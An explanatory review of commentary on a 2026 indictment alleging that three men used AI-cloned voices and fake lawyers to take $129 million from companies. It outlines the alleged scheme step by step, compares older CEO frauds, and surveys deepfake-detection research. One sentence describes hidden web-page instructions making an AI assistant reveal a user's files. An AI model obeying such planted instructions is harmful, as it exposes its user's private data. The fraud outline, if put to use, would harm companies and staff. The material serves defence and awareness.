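# Commentary on verification and trust after the $129 million AI CEO impersonation indictment

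## The charges, the alleged scheme and who commented

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced an indictment of three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. They allege that the three and their associates took about $129 million from companies around the world by using artificial intelligence (AI) to impersonate chief executives and by posing as lawyers. The charges are unproven, and the law presumes the men innocent.

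Over the next three weeks, several security writers, a press-freedom nonprofit and a technology consultancy published commentary on the case. Much of it dealt with a problem older than AI. Employees move company money because a senior person asks them to, and they often judge who is asking by a voice, a face or the name on an email. The commentators recommended alternatives to that judgment, from watching for warning signs to rules about who must confirm a payment.

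A deepfake is audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A wire transfer is a direct bank-to-bank payment that is fast and hard to reverse. In CEO fraud, someone poses as a senior executive to get an employee to send money. Business email compromise is payment fraud that uses a hacked or imitated business email account, and it often overlaps with CEO fraud. Palmer (2026), in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, treats the case as CEO fraud, which he describes as an evolution of business email compromise that adds convincing audio or video of the boss to the usual request for money. The alleged scheme usually opened with an email, so both labels fit.

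### The charges

The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York and the FBI's New York field office announced the case jointly. The main public account is the US Department of Justice's press release *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. According to the release, Soall was arrested in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August, and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September.

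The United States has asked for the extradition of all three men. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* mentions one defendant facing extradition from London, who must be Sheetrit, the only one arrested in Britain. On 27 November, Heaton (2026) wrote in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that the requests were still pending and that no court had convicted any of the men on these charges.

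*Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) lists seven counts against each man: one of wire fraud, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, two of money laundering, one of conspiracy to launder money, and two of aggravated identity theft. Wire fraud is the US federal offense of carrying out a fraud by electronic communication, whether or not it involves a wire transfer. Aggravated identity theft means using a real person's identity while committing another serious crime, and the men are charged with it because the callers allegedly used the names of actual people. The maximum sentence is two years for each identity theft count and 20 years for each of the other five, which adds up to the widely reported 104 years.

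Prosecutors allege that Soall, 41, played the lawyers, most of them British, using a handwritten script. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* gives his nationality as Spanish-British. Hazan, 54, an Israeli, and Sheetrit, 42, who holds Israeli and Emirati nationality, allegedly laundered the proceeds. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Hazan boasted of laundering money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the previous three years. A federal court in New York convicted Hazan of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008. Kapko's report does not say which member of the group allegedly played the chief executives, and the indictment refers throughout to co-conspirators beyond the three defendants.

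Sheetrit denies the charges. Edelson describes him as the founder of a digital marketing company, Over The Top SEO, with stated interests in cybersecurity and AI. His lawyers, Sharon Nahari and Shay Shorer, sent Kapko a statement on 6 November saying that their client "has no connection to this matter". They said that Sheetrit advises a range of clients, and that specialist expertise or advisory services cannot in themselves establish complicity. The statement suggests that the defense may argue that Sheetrit dealt with people in the case only as a professional adviser, though the lawyers do not say that he advised any of them. There is no comparable statement from the other two. The Associated Press, in a story ABC News ran as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), got no immediate reply from Soall's lawyers and could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer.

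### How the scheme allegedly worked

According to the court records Kapko cites, the scheme took place between July 2024 and February 2026. Prosecutors say the group looked for employees, typically in accounting, who were authorized to approve a large wire transfer on their own.

1. The employee received an email through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign. It appeared to come from the chief executive, spoke of a confidential transaction and asked the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).
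2. A phone or video call followed. The caller used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and, in some cases, face.
3. The supposed chief executive referred the employee to an outside lawyer at a major international firm, said to be handling the deal. Another member of the group played the lawyer.
4. The supposed lawyer told the employee to wire a large sum to a particular bank account, which the group controlled.
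5. The group converted the money into cryptocurrency and divided it.

The best-documented example dates from 8 October 2024. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the email from the indictment, which went to an employee of a New York investment bank: "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on." The email came with an NDA and the name of an outside lawyer, whom the employee was to contact about a "compliance call" later that day. Here the lawyer was introduced in the first email, before any imitation of the chief executive's voice, so the order above is best read as the usual pattern, with some variation between targets.

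A quick search would have turned up the lawyers' names. According to Brinsa, the group generally impersonated real attorneys at real firms, and Kapko reports that some of those firms were among the 50 largest in the world. E-signature requests and NDAs are also ordinary in corporate acquisitions. The sequence might have seemed familiar to an employee who had worked on a real deal, and other employees would have had little to compare it with.

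The last two steps are why the timing of any check matters so much. The receiving accounts were in at least nine countries: Austria, China, Greece, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Markovic (2026), in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, reports that the group converted each payment to cryptocurrency once it arrived, to hide where the money came from and who controlled it. A company that discovered the fraud a week later would have had to trace the money through a foreign bank and then through cryptocurrency.

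### Who lost money, and how much

Press reports identify the victims by type and place. The amounts below come from Kapko, except for New York, where the figure and the outcome come from Edelson and Brinsa.

| Company | Amount |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | almost $11.6 million |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5.2 million |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4.8 million |
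| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4.6 million |
| Hospital system, California | nearly $3 million |
| Bank, Rhode Island | nearly $2.7 million |
| Investment bank, New York | about $2.85 million, authorized but stopped |

Other outlets give slightly different amounts, apparently because of rounding. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports $2.6 million for the Rhode Island bank, and *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) reports about $5 million for the pet food company. The discrepancy over New York is more serious. Kapko counts it as a loss, but Edelson and Brinsa both report that the firm's own staff stopped the wire after the employee had authorized it. Their accounts are more specific on this point, and Brinsa cites the indictment for it, so the total should exclude New York.

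Without it, the six remaining losses total about $32 million, roughly a quarter of the $129 million. The other $97 million or so came from companies that the press reports do not describe. If those companies lost sums in the same range as the six, a rough guess is that there were between eight and 36 of them. Prosecutors may well have singled out the larger losses, in which case there would be more companies with smaller ones.

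Either way, it would be far below the number of companies the defendants targeted, which the Associated Press, citing the indictment, puts in the thousands. Most of these approaches must have failed, because if even 2,000 companies had paid, the average loss would have been under $65,000, and the smallest listed loss is nearly $2.7 million. Press accounts of the indictment do not give the number of employees who ignored the email or became suspicious on the call, or the number of companies with a rule that blocked the payment. This limits the lessons that can be drawn from the case, because the losses show where companies failed, but there is almost no information about what worked apart from the New York wire.

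### Who commented

The trade press mostly reported the charges and left the advice to others. Kapko at CyberScoop, Greig at The Record and Li at the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, relied on court papers and official statements, and none quoted an outside expert on how companies should verify payments. SecurityWeek ran an Associated Press story, *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026), rather than its own commentary. Woollacott (2026) recounted the allegations for IT Pro in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*. Markovic, at Help Net Security, also cited a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the past 12 months, and 36% reported one on a video call.

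The advice came from a smaller, more mixed group. Markus Brinsa, founder and chief executive of SEIKOURI, writes a series on AI failures called *Chatbots Behaving Badly*. Brinsa's commentary, published on 9 November, follows the indictment more closely than the others do, quotes from the email and the lawyer's script, and ends with a short list of recommended checks.

Two pieces appeared on 11 November. Martin Shelton wrote one of them, *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs*, for the Freedom of the Press Foundation's weekly digital security newsletter. The nonprofit trains journalists in digital security and maintains software to protect their sources. Shelton therefore writes for individuals who might receive a call from an impersonator, and starts with the warning signs they could notice. A finance department designing a payment process has somewhat different needs.

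The other piece that day was Schneier (2026), *Three People Arrested for AI-Enhanced Impersonation Fraud*. Bruce Schneier is a cryptographer and one of the best-known writers on computer security, so the post probably reached more readers than most of the others. Nearly all of the short post is a quotation from The Guardian's news report. Schneier adds that the crime can be lucrative and classes the case as security from AI, as distinct from security of AI or security with AI. The post recommends no checks, so it should not be cited in support of any particular one. In the comments, a reader, Clive Robinson, asked whether the blame belonged to the frightened or overworked employee or to the employee's bosses.

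Danny Palmer, a cybersecurity journalist, followed on 12 November in a personal newsletter, *Lingua Cyberneticus*. Palmer focuses mainly on why people comply, and attributes much of it to the power difference between a chief executive and the person receiving the call.

Carl Heaton published last, on 27 November, and has the most direct commercial interest. Heaton writes for Steelwise, a technology advisory firm in Sheffield, England, that sells advice on the kind of controls the article recommends. Before the indictment became public, *Stop training staff to spot the fake* (Heaton, 2026), dated 21 October, had argued that companies should verify requests and stop relying on staff to detect imitations. The November article applies the same view to a new example. Neither fact makes the argument wrong. The October article describes the remedy as "a change of approach, not a purchase", so it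 does not promote detection software, but advisory firms make money by advising on such changes.

These writers also worked from much the same material. Schneier took the facts from The Guardian, which took them from the Justice Department's press release. Shelton links to both, Palmer links to the press release, and Heaton quotes the US Attorney's statement. Brinsa also lists the indictment, which is another prosecution document. When the commentators agree about what happened inside the victim companies, they are repeating a single account that the prosecution has to prove.

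## How much of the fraud depended on AI

The commentators rely on the same prosecution account but disagree about how much AI mattered. Some think AI made the crime possible, or at least far more profitable. Others see an old confidence trick to which the group allegedly added AI. The answer affects what a company should do next. Software that detects cloned voices might prevent many of the losses if employees paid because of the voice. But if they paid because of the story around it, the same fraud could work with a human mimic or a plain email, which the software would not detect.

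### The argument that AI made the difference

Prosecutors emphasized the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), which closely follows the press release, reports that US Attorney Jamie McDonald warned of people who use the technology "to pursue criminal goals" and urged businesses to consider how to protect themselves. James Barnacle, who heads the FBI's New York office, said the alleged scheme showed that criminals can exploit advanced technology for large-scale fraud.

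Neither official claimed that the fraud would have failed without AI, and the prosecution does not have to prove it. None of the seven counts is specific to AI, and a caller who was good at imitating voices could commit wire fraud and aggravated identity theft without it. A jury could therefore convict on every count without deciding how much the cloned voices contributed, so a trial may not settle the question.

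Palmer goes further than the officials and argues that deepfakes have "super-charged" scams of this kind. Palmer says fraudsters can imitate a boss using media interviews and other public appearances, and employees believe the imitation. Palmer also blames large technology companies, naming Google and OpenAI, for releasing powerful tools with few safeguards. That criticism cannot be tested in this case because prosecutors have not publicly identified the tools. The rest of the argument is fairly modest. Palmer attributes much of the compliance to the pressure to obey a chief executive, which also works by email, so on that explanation AI makes an existing pressure more convincing.

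Schneier's surprise at how lucrative the crime can be is a remark about the money and does not credit AI with it. The post gives no examples of its three parts of AI security, but ordinary ones are easy to supply:

- **Security of AI** means protecting AI systems from attack. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that an AI assistant reading it reveals its user's private files.
- **Security with AI** means using AI as a defense, as a bank does when its software learns a customer's usual payments and holds one that looks out of place.
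- **Security from AI** means protecting people against harmful uses of AI. Schneier puts the impersonation case here.

The division is useful because a defense of one kind may do nothing for another. For example, protecting a voice-cloning program from hackers would not help the employee on the phone. But the division does not measure how much AI added to a crime. The case would belong under security from AI whether the cloned voice was a large or small part of what persuaded the employee. Schneier also recommends no verification practice that might suggest how large a part it was.

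### What "super intelligence" meant, and what tools the group used

The announcement may have made the technology sound more advanced than anything in the allegations. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities, and nobody alleges that the defendants had one.

The likely explanation is a change in government vocabulary. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" on 29 September 2026, about five weeks before prosecutors announced the case. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directs every executive department and agency to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in public communications and most other documents. The order keeps the existing legal definition of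 AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and so probably includes email spam filters. No published account ties the order to this press release, but the Justice Department is an executive department, and Bot Mutiny notes that the release uses "SI" throughout and never "artificial intelligence".

The commentators disagree about whether the phrase also appears in the indictment. Palmer writes that it appears throughout "the documents" and dismisses it as silly. Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, reports that the indictment refers simply to artificial intelligence. Brinsa is more reliable on this point because that article lists the indictment as a source and quotes from it, while Palmer links only to the press release. Some readers never saw the new term, because ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate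 execs* (2026) wrote "AI technology" in place of McDonald's "SI technology" when it introduced the remark about the technology's "tremendous potential".

Very little is public about the tools. According to Bot Mutiny, prosecutors named no product in the release and did not explain how the imitation worked. Voice-cloning software generally learns a voice from recordings, then either converts a caller's speech into that voice live or produces speech from typed text. Live conversion would have let a practiced con artist improvise, while typing would have made a natural conversation harder. It is hard to estimate how much work AI saved the group without knowing which method it allegedly used or what that method cost.

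It is also unclear whether the group used AI to play the lawyers. Greig reports that it did, and ABC News says the group imitated attorneys' voices with AI. Palmer found no detail on whether the lawyers were deepfakes or just people on the phone. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried opens by saying the three are accused of using AI to impersonate executives and attorneys, but its description of the calls mentions AI only for the chief executive.

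AI would have been less necessary for impersonating the lawyers. An employee might know the chief executive's voice but would rarely have heard a particular lawyer at an outside firm. Soall, who allegedly played most of the lawyers, lives in Spain and the United Kingdom, according to Edelson. The lawyers were mainly British, so an unaltered voice could have been enough. If so, AI played no part in the call on which the employee received the payment instructions, which would weaken the claim that the fraud depended on AI.

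### The argument that AI was added to an old trick

Brinsa makes the fullest case for this view. Brinsa points out that no AI model malfunctioned and that, if the prosecutors are right, the voice cloning did what its users wanted. Most of what made the deception convincing was ordinary: an email sent through an e-signature service, a non-disclosure agreement, the names of real law firms and a handwritten script. Brinsa suggests that the script might be the most revealing piece of technology in the case. Heaton similarly argues that the fraud succeeded because companies accepted a convincing voice as authorization for a payment, and that the fakes did not have to be perfect.

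Brinsa's list shows that the group allegedly needed much more than AI, but it does not show that the group could have succeeded without it. An employee who spoke to the chief executive every week might have hung up on a stranger's voice, however good the paperwork was. But in a large hospital system, someone in accounting may never have spoken to the chief executive, and any confident voice might have convinced them. Press accounts of the indictment do not establish how well the employees who made the payments knew the people they thought they were hearing.

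The attempt to defraud the New York investment bank gives Brinsa's view some support. The October 2024 email named the outside lawyer from the start, and the employee later authorized about $2.85 million. Neither Brinsa nor Edelson describes a call from the supposed chief executive in this attempt. There may have been one, since the group usually tried to arrange a call. But based on the published facts, the example that reporters describe in most detail might not have involved a cloned voice.

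Clive Robinson, the reader who commented under Schneier's post, recalls an accountant who was indirectly involved in what Robinson calls the first major fraud by fax machine. Businesses had previously used telex, a network of machines that exchanged typed messages, and a telex had a recognized legal status. People wrongly assumed that a fax had the same status. Robinson claims that most new technologies bring a new-looking form of fraud, which declines once people get used to it or stop using the technology.

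Robinson gives no names, dates or amounts, so the story is useful as an illustration but weak as evidence. The mistake it describes could easily recur. For most of the telephone's history, imitating a particular person's voice well took talent, so a familiar voice was a reasonable sign of who was calling. Employees may still trust a familiar voice as if that were the case.

The comparison also gives some support to the view that the technology mattered. If people trusted faxes for a reason that no longer applied, the new machine did create an opportunity, even though the lie was old. Offices could stop using faxes, but people will not stop talking to each other. That seems to leave only one of the two ways Robinson expects such frauds to decline, which is for people to become less trusting of voices.

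### Frauds that worked without a cloned voice

Older cases are a better test than analogy of how much the fraud depended on AI. In June 2016, before the word "deepfake" was in use, Israeli prosecutors indicted four immigrants from France for allegedly impersonating company executives. Courthouse News' *Israel indicts four in 9.1M euro CEO scam* puts the losses of five European companies at about €9.1 million, or more than $10 million, and reports that the case involved about two dozen other businesses. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies*, apparently about the same investigation, describes callers who claimed to be senior executives and ordered money transfers. Such frauds were already known as the "Fake-CEO scam" and had cost companies an estimated $1.8 billion in two years.

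One alleged payment in that case was larger than five of the six completed losses that prosecutors itemized in New York. According to the Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* (2016), the defendants posed as an employee of Chanel and persuaded the perfume chain ICI Paris XL to send almost $6.2 million to a bank account in Bulgaria. They allegedly used fake email accounts, forged documents and an invented "clearing firm" that was to receive the payments, so a payment that large evidently did not require a cloned voice.

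The impostor in the Chanel example claimed to work for another company, and the staff at ICI Paris XL may not have known what that person sounded like. The New York indictment, by contrast, describes people posing as the target's own chief executive. AI may have let fraudsters impersonate a wider range of people, including some whom the victim would recognize.

Fraudsters could also imitate a well-known face without AI. From 2015, a group posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then the French defense minister, and asked wealthy people and organizations for secret payments, mostly to free hostages, saying that France could not officially pay ransoms. On some video calls, one of them wore a silicone mask of Le Drian's face and sat in a fake ministerial office. The group took about €55 million, and in 2020 a Paris court convicted two men of leading the fraud.

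Like the alleged New York scheme, the Le Drian fraud relied on a powerful person, an urgent secret, and a voice or face that made the request believable. A mask takes time to make and imitates one person, while software can imitate any executive whose recordings are online. AI might therefore have increased the profits of a group that allegedly targeted thousands of companies. But most of those companies may have received only an email, and mass emails do not require AI. Nobody can judge how much the group gained from AI unless prosecutors disclose how many targets got as far as a call.

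The largest comparable fraud was also the simplest technically. On 24 April 2026, a federal jury in Toledo, Ohio, convicted three people over a scheme that took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims. Another 22 defendants had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio's *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims*. Fraudsters broke into email accounts and read the messages to learn how each victim did business. They then sent a plausible payment request to the account's owner or to someone the owner corresponded with. The prosecutors' account does not mention AI or voice imitation. One business sent $2.7 million to a shell company, nearly the same amount that the Rhode Island bank allegedly lost to the group in New York.

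The Ohio total is about two-thirds larger than the $129 million, so AI is not necessary to steal on this scale. The average Ohio loss was much smaller, however, at most about $215,000 per victim, compared with an average of $5.3 million for the six itemized losses in New York. AI may not explain the difference, because prosecutors may have picked out the largest New York losses, and the pretexts were also different. The amount in a routine business payment has to look normal to the person paying it, while an invented acquisition can explain almost any sum. The Le Drian group, which used a mask rather than AI, also obtained very large payments by claiming a secret emergency.

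AI may have made it unnecessary to hack a victim's email. The fraudsters in the Ohio case needed that access before they could write a convincing request. Published accounts of the New York indictment describe no hacking, and the group could have found the names of executives and lawyers online. A familiar voice might have made up for the lack of inside knowledge. If so, AI made the fraud possible for people who could not break into an email account, even if it did not raise the amount they could steal from each victim.

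These cases show that this kind of fraud does not require AI. It is still unclear whether AI made the fraud more successful. The best evidence would be a comparison of how often employees paid after hearing a cloned voice with how often they paid after an email or an ordinary call. With thousands of alleged targets, investigators might be able to make that comparison, but none is public.

### What the loss statistics can show

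National fraud totals for 2022 to 2024 do not show how much of the money involved AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded losses to business email compromise of about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, the year the alleged scheme began. Voice cloning became much easier to obtain over those three years, but the total barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI had transformed this type of fraud by 2024, because the totals combine schemes like the one in Ohio with those that involve a call, and a rise in one could hide a fall in the other.

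The recent trend is steeper in Britain. Heaton cites figures for the first half of 2026 from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. Losses to CEO fraud more than doubled to £3.3 million, and the average loss per case was the highest of any type of scam. Losses to all authorized push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money, rose 22% to £316 million, and CEO fraud made up about 1% of that. Invoice and mandate fraud, in which someone convinces the victim that a supplier's bank details have changed, cost £18.7 million, more than five times as much as CEO fraud.

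The doubling amounts to an increase of only roughly £2 million. That is about the size of the smallest itemized loss in the New York case, nearly $2.7 million, so a single successful call could account for it. The UK financial technology company's alleged loss of $11.6 million is more than twice Britain's CEO fraud total for the half-year, so it must have happened earlier or fallen outside the UK Finance count. UK Finance also sorts these losses by the story the victim believed, and the CEO fraud figure does not show whether the impersonator used a cloned voice, an ordinary phone call or an email.

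Palmer cites an analysis by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy and security software, that put losses to deepfake-enabled fraud at more than $1 billion in 2025, up from $35 million in 2020. Surfshark has a commercial interest in the subject, and some of the growth may come from victims and reporters becoming quicker to recognize deepfakes. A more basic problem is that such totals count all the money lost in frauds that involved a deepfake, whether or not the deepfake caused the loss. The whole $129 million could be included, even any payment that an employee would have made because of the email and the lawyer alone.

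## Why a familiar voice or face does not prove who is calling

Employees have long relied on whether a caller sounds or looks like the boss. Voice cloning makes that check less reliable, although these frauds do not depend on cloning. Several commentators conclude that the check should no longer count toward releasing a payment. Their argument depends partly on how well people can tell a fake from the real thing, and partly on separating three steps that tend to merge in a phone call.

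### Recognizing, authenticating and authorizing

Recognition means that an employee hears a voice and thinks it is the chief executive's. Authentication means establishing that the caller really is the chief executive. Authorization means establishing that the chief executive may order this particular payment. A bank customer, for example, can prove her identity with a passport and still be unable to withdraw money from an account that requires two signatures. An employee who wires money because the caller sounds right has relied on recognition without authenticating the caller or checking the authorization.

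The argument against relying on voice and video then goes as follows:

1. Employees treat a voice or face they recognize as proof of who is calling.
2. An outsider can now produce that voice or face.
3. Something an outsider can produce proves nothing about who is calling.
4. A recognized voice or face should therefore not release a payment.

IOActive, a security firm that used cloned voices in a test attack on an organization, writes in *Deepfake Defense* (2025) that "a familiar voice is not identity." *Why Your Next "Urgent Call from the CEO" Might Be Synthetic*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, turns that conclusion into a "No Voice-Only Authorization" rule, which bans approving a wire transfer by phone alone.

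The evidence that employees treat a familiar voice as proof is mostly anecdotal. Lewis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Stupidity*, introduces the New York case by asking readers to imagine recognizing their chief executive's voice and following orders. Mehta, in an article for the security training organization SANS, tells an invented story about an employee who sends a confidential report because he sees his manager's face and hears her voice on a video call. Shumaker lists the same assumption among the gaps it finds across industries, but gives no figures. Some employees may comply because they never ask whether the caller is genuine, not because they think of the voice as proof.

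*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) distinguishes two ways of relying on a voice. A bank might use it formally, as an authentication factor for approving transfers, while an employee might use it informally, as a reason to trust an instruction from the boss. A company can end the formal use by changing a policy, but the informal use is harder to end because it didn't come from a policy.

### How well people detect cloned voices

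Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether an outsider can produce a convincing copy of someone's voice. They used a commercial ElevenLabs service to clone the voices of 220 people in the United States from only two recordings of each person. They recruited 604 listeners online and divided them between two experiments.

In one study, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of voice clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not tell the listeners that software had generated some of the voices. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83% when one clip was a clone of that person's voice, and 11% when the clips were real recordings of two different people with similar voices.

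These figures give a rough idea of how much cloning has reduced the value of recognizing a voice. Suppose an employee thinks the caller is equally likely to be the boss or an impostor, then decides that the voice is the boss's. If the impostor could only be a person with a similar voice, the odds that the boss is calling are now about nine to one (100% against 11%). If the impostor has a clone, the odds are about six to five (100% against 83%). The drop is large, although the listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and someone who talks to the boss every day might do better.

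A familiar voice is now poor evidence of who is calling, though it is still some evidence, because odds of six to five are better than even. A multimillion-dollar wire that is hard to reverse needs much better evidence.

In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. An employee with the same error rates would miss about 39% of impostors using cloned voices and wrongly challenge the real boss about a third of the time.

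A 39% success rate would be enough for a group that can keep calling. If fraudsters called one employee at each of ten companies, and each employee had a 61% chance of noticing the clone, the chance that all ten would notice would be less than 1%. An employee who believes the voice may still not pay, but the six losses that prosecutors itemize in the New York case average about $5.3 million, so one payment could make up for many failed calls.

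A fake voice could be easier or harder to detect on a real call than in the experiment. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners could not ask questions. But they could give the voice their full attention, while an employee on a call is also thinking about the deal. Listeners judged longer clips more accurately, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, though the effect of scripting was not statistically significant. Open-ended questions may work less well against software that converts an impostor's speech live, because the hesitations and changes of tone would come from a real person.

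Other studies give broadly similar results. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites one in which more than 1,200 participants were right 73% of the time. Barrington and colleagues point out that the fakes in that study did not come from the best commercial tools. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies that put average accuracy for fake audio at 62%, though that average comes from only eight results and has a wide margin of error. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that listening alone does not reliably detect fakes under realistic conditions.

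Earlier research found that people rate some AI-generated faces as more human than photographs of real people. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it. People can still hear some difference between cloned and real voices, but this ability is too weak to protect a large payment.

### Faces on video

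People do somewhat better with video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants made 780 judgments about recorded clips. They missed the deepfake in 108 of 390 cases (28%) and wrongly called a real video fake in 82 of 390 (21%). They were about equally confident when judging real and fake videos. This is a problem for any company that tells staff to check when in doubt, because an employee watching a good fake may not feel any doubt.

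Knowing the person does not seem to help much either. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed 24 people silent clips, mostly of celebrities. Participants accepted 27% of the manipulated clips as authentic, and 32% of those showing a widely recognizable person, but they identified human look-alikes 95% of the time.

Arisoy and colleagues also tested whether people's brains or eyes respond differently to a deepfake even when they consciously accept it as real. They found no significant difference between responses to real and deepfake videos. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a small difference, although the same equipment did detect different responses to the look-alikes. If there really is no difference, training cannot draw on an unconscious ability to detect deepfakes.

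Palmer describes a friend who posted a real video of himself next to a deepfake. Palmer expected the fake to be easy to pick out, but viewers could not readily tell which was which. The viewers had the advantage of knowing that one video was fake, which an employee on a call does not have.

All of these results come from recorded clips. Faking a live call is harder because the software has to alter each frame as the impostor moves, but this is getting easier. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a program that needs only one picture of the person being impersonated. It took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition video, and the researchers note that lowering the resolution would make it fast enough for a live call.

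*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes live face swaps that ran on one computer with a single graphics card and reached the call through a virtual camera, software that a video app treats as a webcam. The researchers matched each participant with a target of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either is especially likely to break the illusion. Outsiders can therefore fake a face live, but how well they do it depends partly on whose face they are copying. A live fake may also look worse than the recorded clips used in the experiments, and unlike someone watching a clip, the employee can ask the caller to turn sideways or wave a hand in front of the camera. The error rates for recorded clips are therefore only a rough guide to live calls.

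### The Arup call

The best-known case of a live call overcoming an employee's doubts happened in Hong Kong. Police described the fraud in February 2024 without naming the company. *Verify the request, not the voice* identifies it as Arup, a British engineering firm.

According to Fisher Phillips' *Deepfake Scammers Steal $25 Million From Company* (2024), a finance employee received an urgent email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and mentioned a secret deal. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other executives. He recognized their faces, voices and even office backgrounds. He then made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). About a week later, he asked the home office how the deal was going and learned that there was no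 deal. A police official said everyone the employee saw on the call was fake.

Fortune (2024) called this an elaborate ruse, and the extra faces were a large part of it. It is normally reasonable to be reassured when several colleagues treat someone as genuine, because they would probably notice a stranger in a real meeting. But that reasoning works only if the colleagues are independent of the person in question. Here, the fraudsters who sent the email had also produced all the colleagues, so the employee had no independent confirmation.

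The case is good evidence that outsiders can fake a familiar face and that seeing one can persuade an employee to pay. It doesn't show how often such calls succeed, because companies that detect a fake executive have little reason to report it. The employee was right to be suspicious of an urgent message about a secret deal, but the video then persuaded him to ignore his suspicion.

### Flaws in the picture and oddities in the request

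The request made the Arup employee suspicious, but much of the public advice on deepfakes concentrates on the picture and sound. The FBI's *Deepfake Media Scams*, a 2025 leaflet produced with the American Bankers Association Foundation, asks readers to check for blurry features, too much or too little blinking, strange hair or teeth, odd shadows, a flat voice, and sound that is out of sync with the picture.

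These signs become rarer as the software improves, and some also occur on genuine calls, where a poor connection can blur a face or delay the sound. People may also rely on the wrong signs. Listeners in the experiments by Barrington and colleagues mentioned background noise 79 times when explaining their decisions, but the noise level had no significant effect on how well they did.

In the Freedom of the Press Foundation's newsletter, Martin Shelton tells readers to look at the request. The warning signs are urgency, pressure to keep the matter quiet, and contact from a leader who does not normally get in touch. In the New York case, the callers allegedly asked for help with a "confidential" transaction, and Shelton comments that most organizations probably do not work that way. The FBI leaflet lists similar warning signs in addition to blinking.

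Oddities in the request should remain useful warning signs for longer than unnatural blinking, which better software can correct. The fraudster will still need the money sent before the employee mentions the deal to the real boss, which is why the request is so often urgent and secret.

Honest requests can show the same signs. A company that is buying another may have good reasons for secrecy and a real deadline, and Shelton accepts that hearing from senior leaders is normal in some jobs. An accountant who works on acquisitions might see all three signs in a genuine deal. The signs are therefore a reason to check a request, but they do not prove fraud by themselves. The Arup employee noticed them, but he treated the video call as the check. A better check would have been a callback, in which he ended the contact and called the chief financial officer on a number the company already held.

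Heaton calls training staff to spot the fake "the wrong job" and objects to making a payment depend on an employee's judgment of a voice or face. Heaton thinks a business should instead ask whether an employee could send a large sum, without anyone else knowing, because two important-sounding people said so. This position is still fairly close to Shelton's. Heaton's rules require staff to call back about any "urgent or unusual" payment request, so staff need some of the awareness that Shelton recommends to recognize such a request.

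### The case for training and detection software

Several advisers would still teach staff to look for flaws. Fisher Phillips recommends training people to notice irregular lighting and unnatural eye movements. *The rise of deepfakes in cybercrime*, from the insurance broker Gallagher, includes subtle discrepancies in audio and video among the things staff should learn to recognize. The best argument for such training is that employees don't need to be right very often. If an employee's suspicion leads only to a callback, a false alarm takes a few minutes, while a correct one could save millions.

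The argument assumes that training improves detection, and the evidence for that is weak. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it. The researchers hope that specialized programs could teach people to use the differences their brains detect. That is possible, since the result of one brief course is little evidence about a longer one, but a company cannot rely on it yet.

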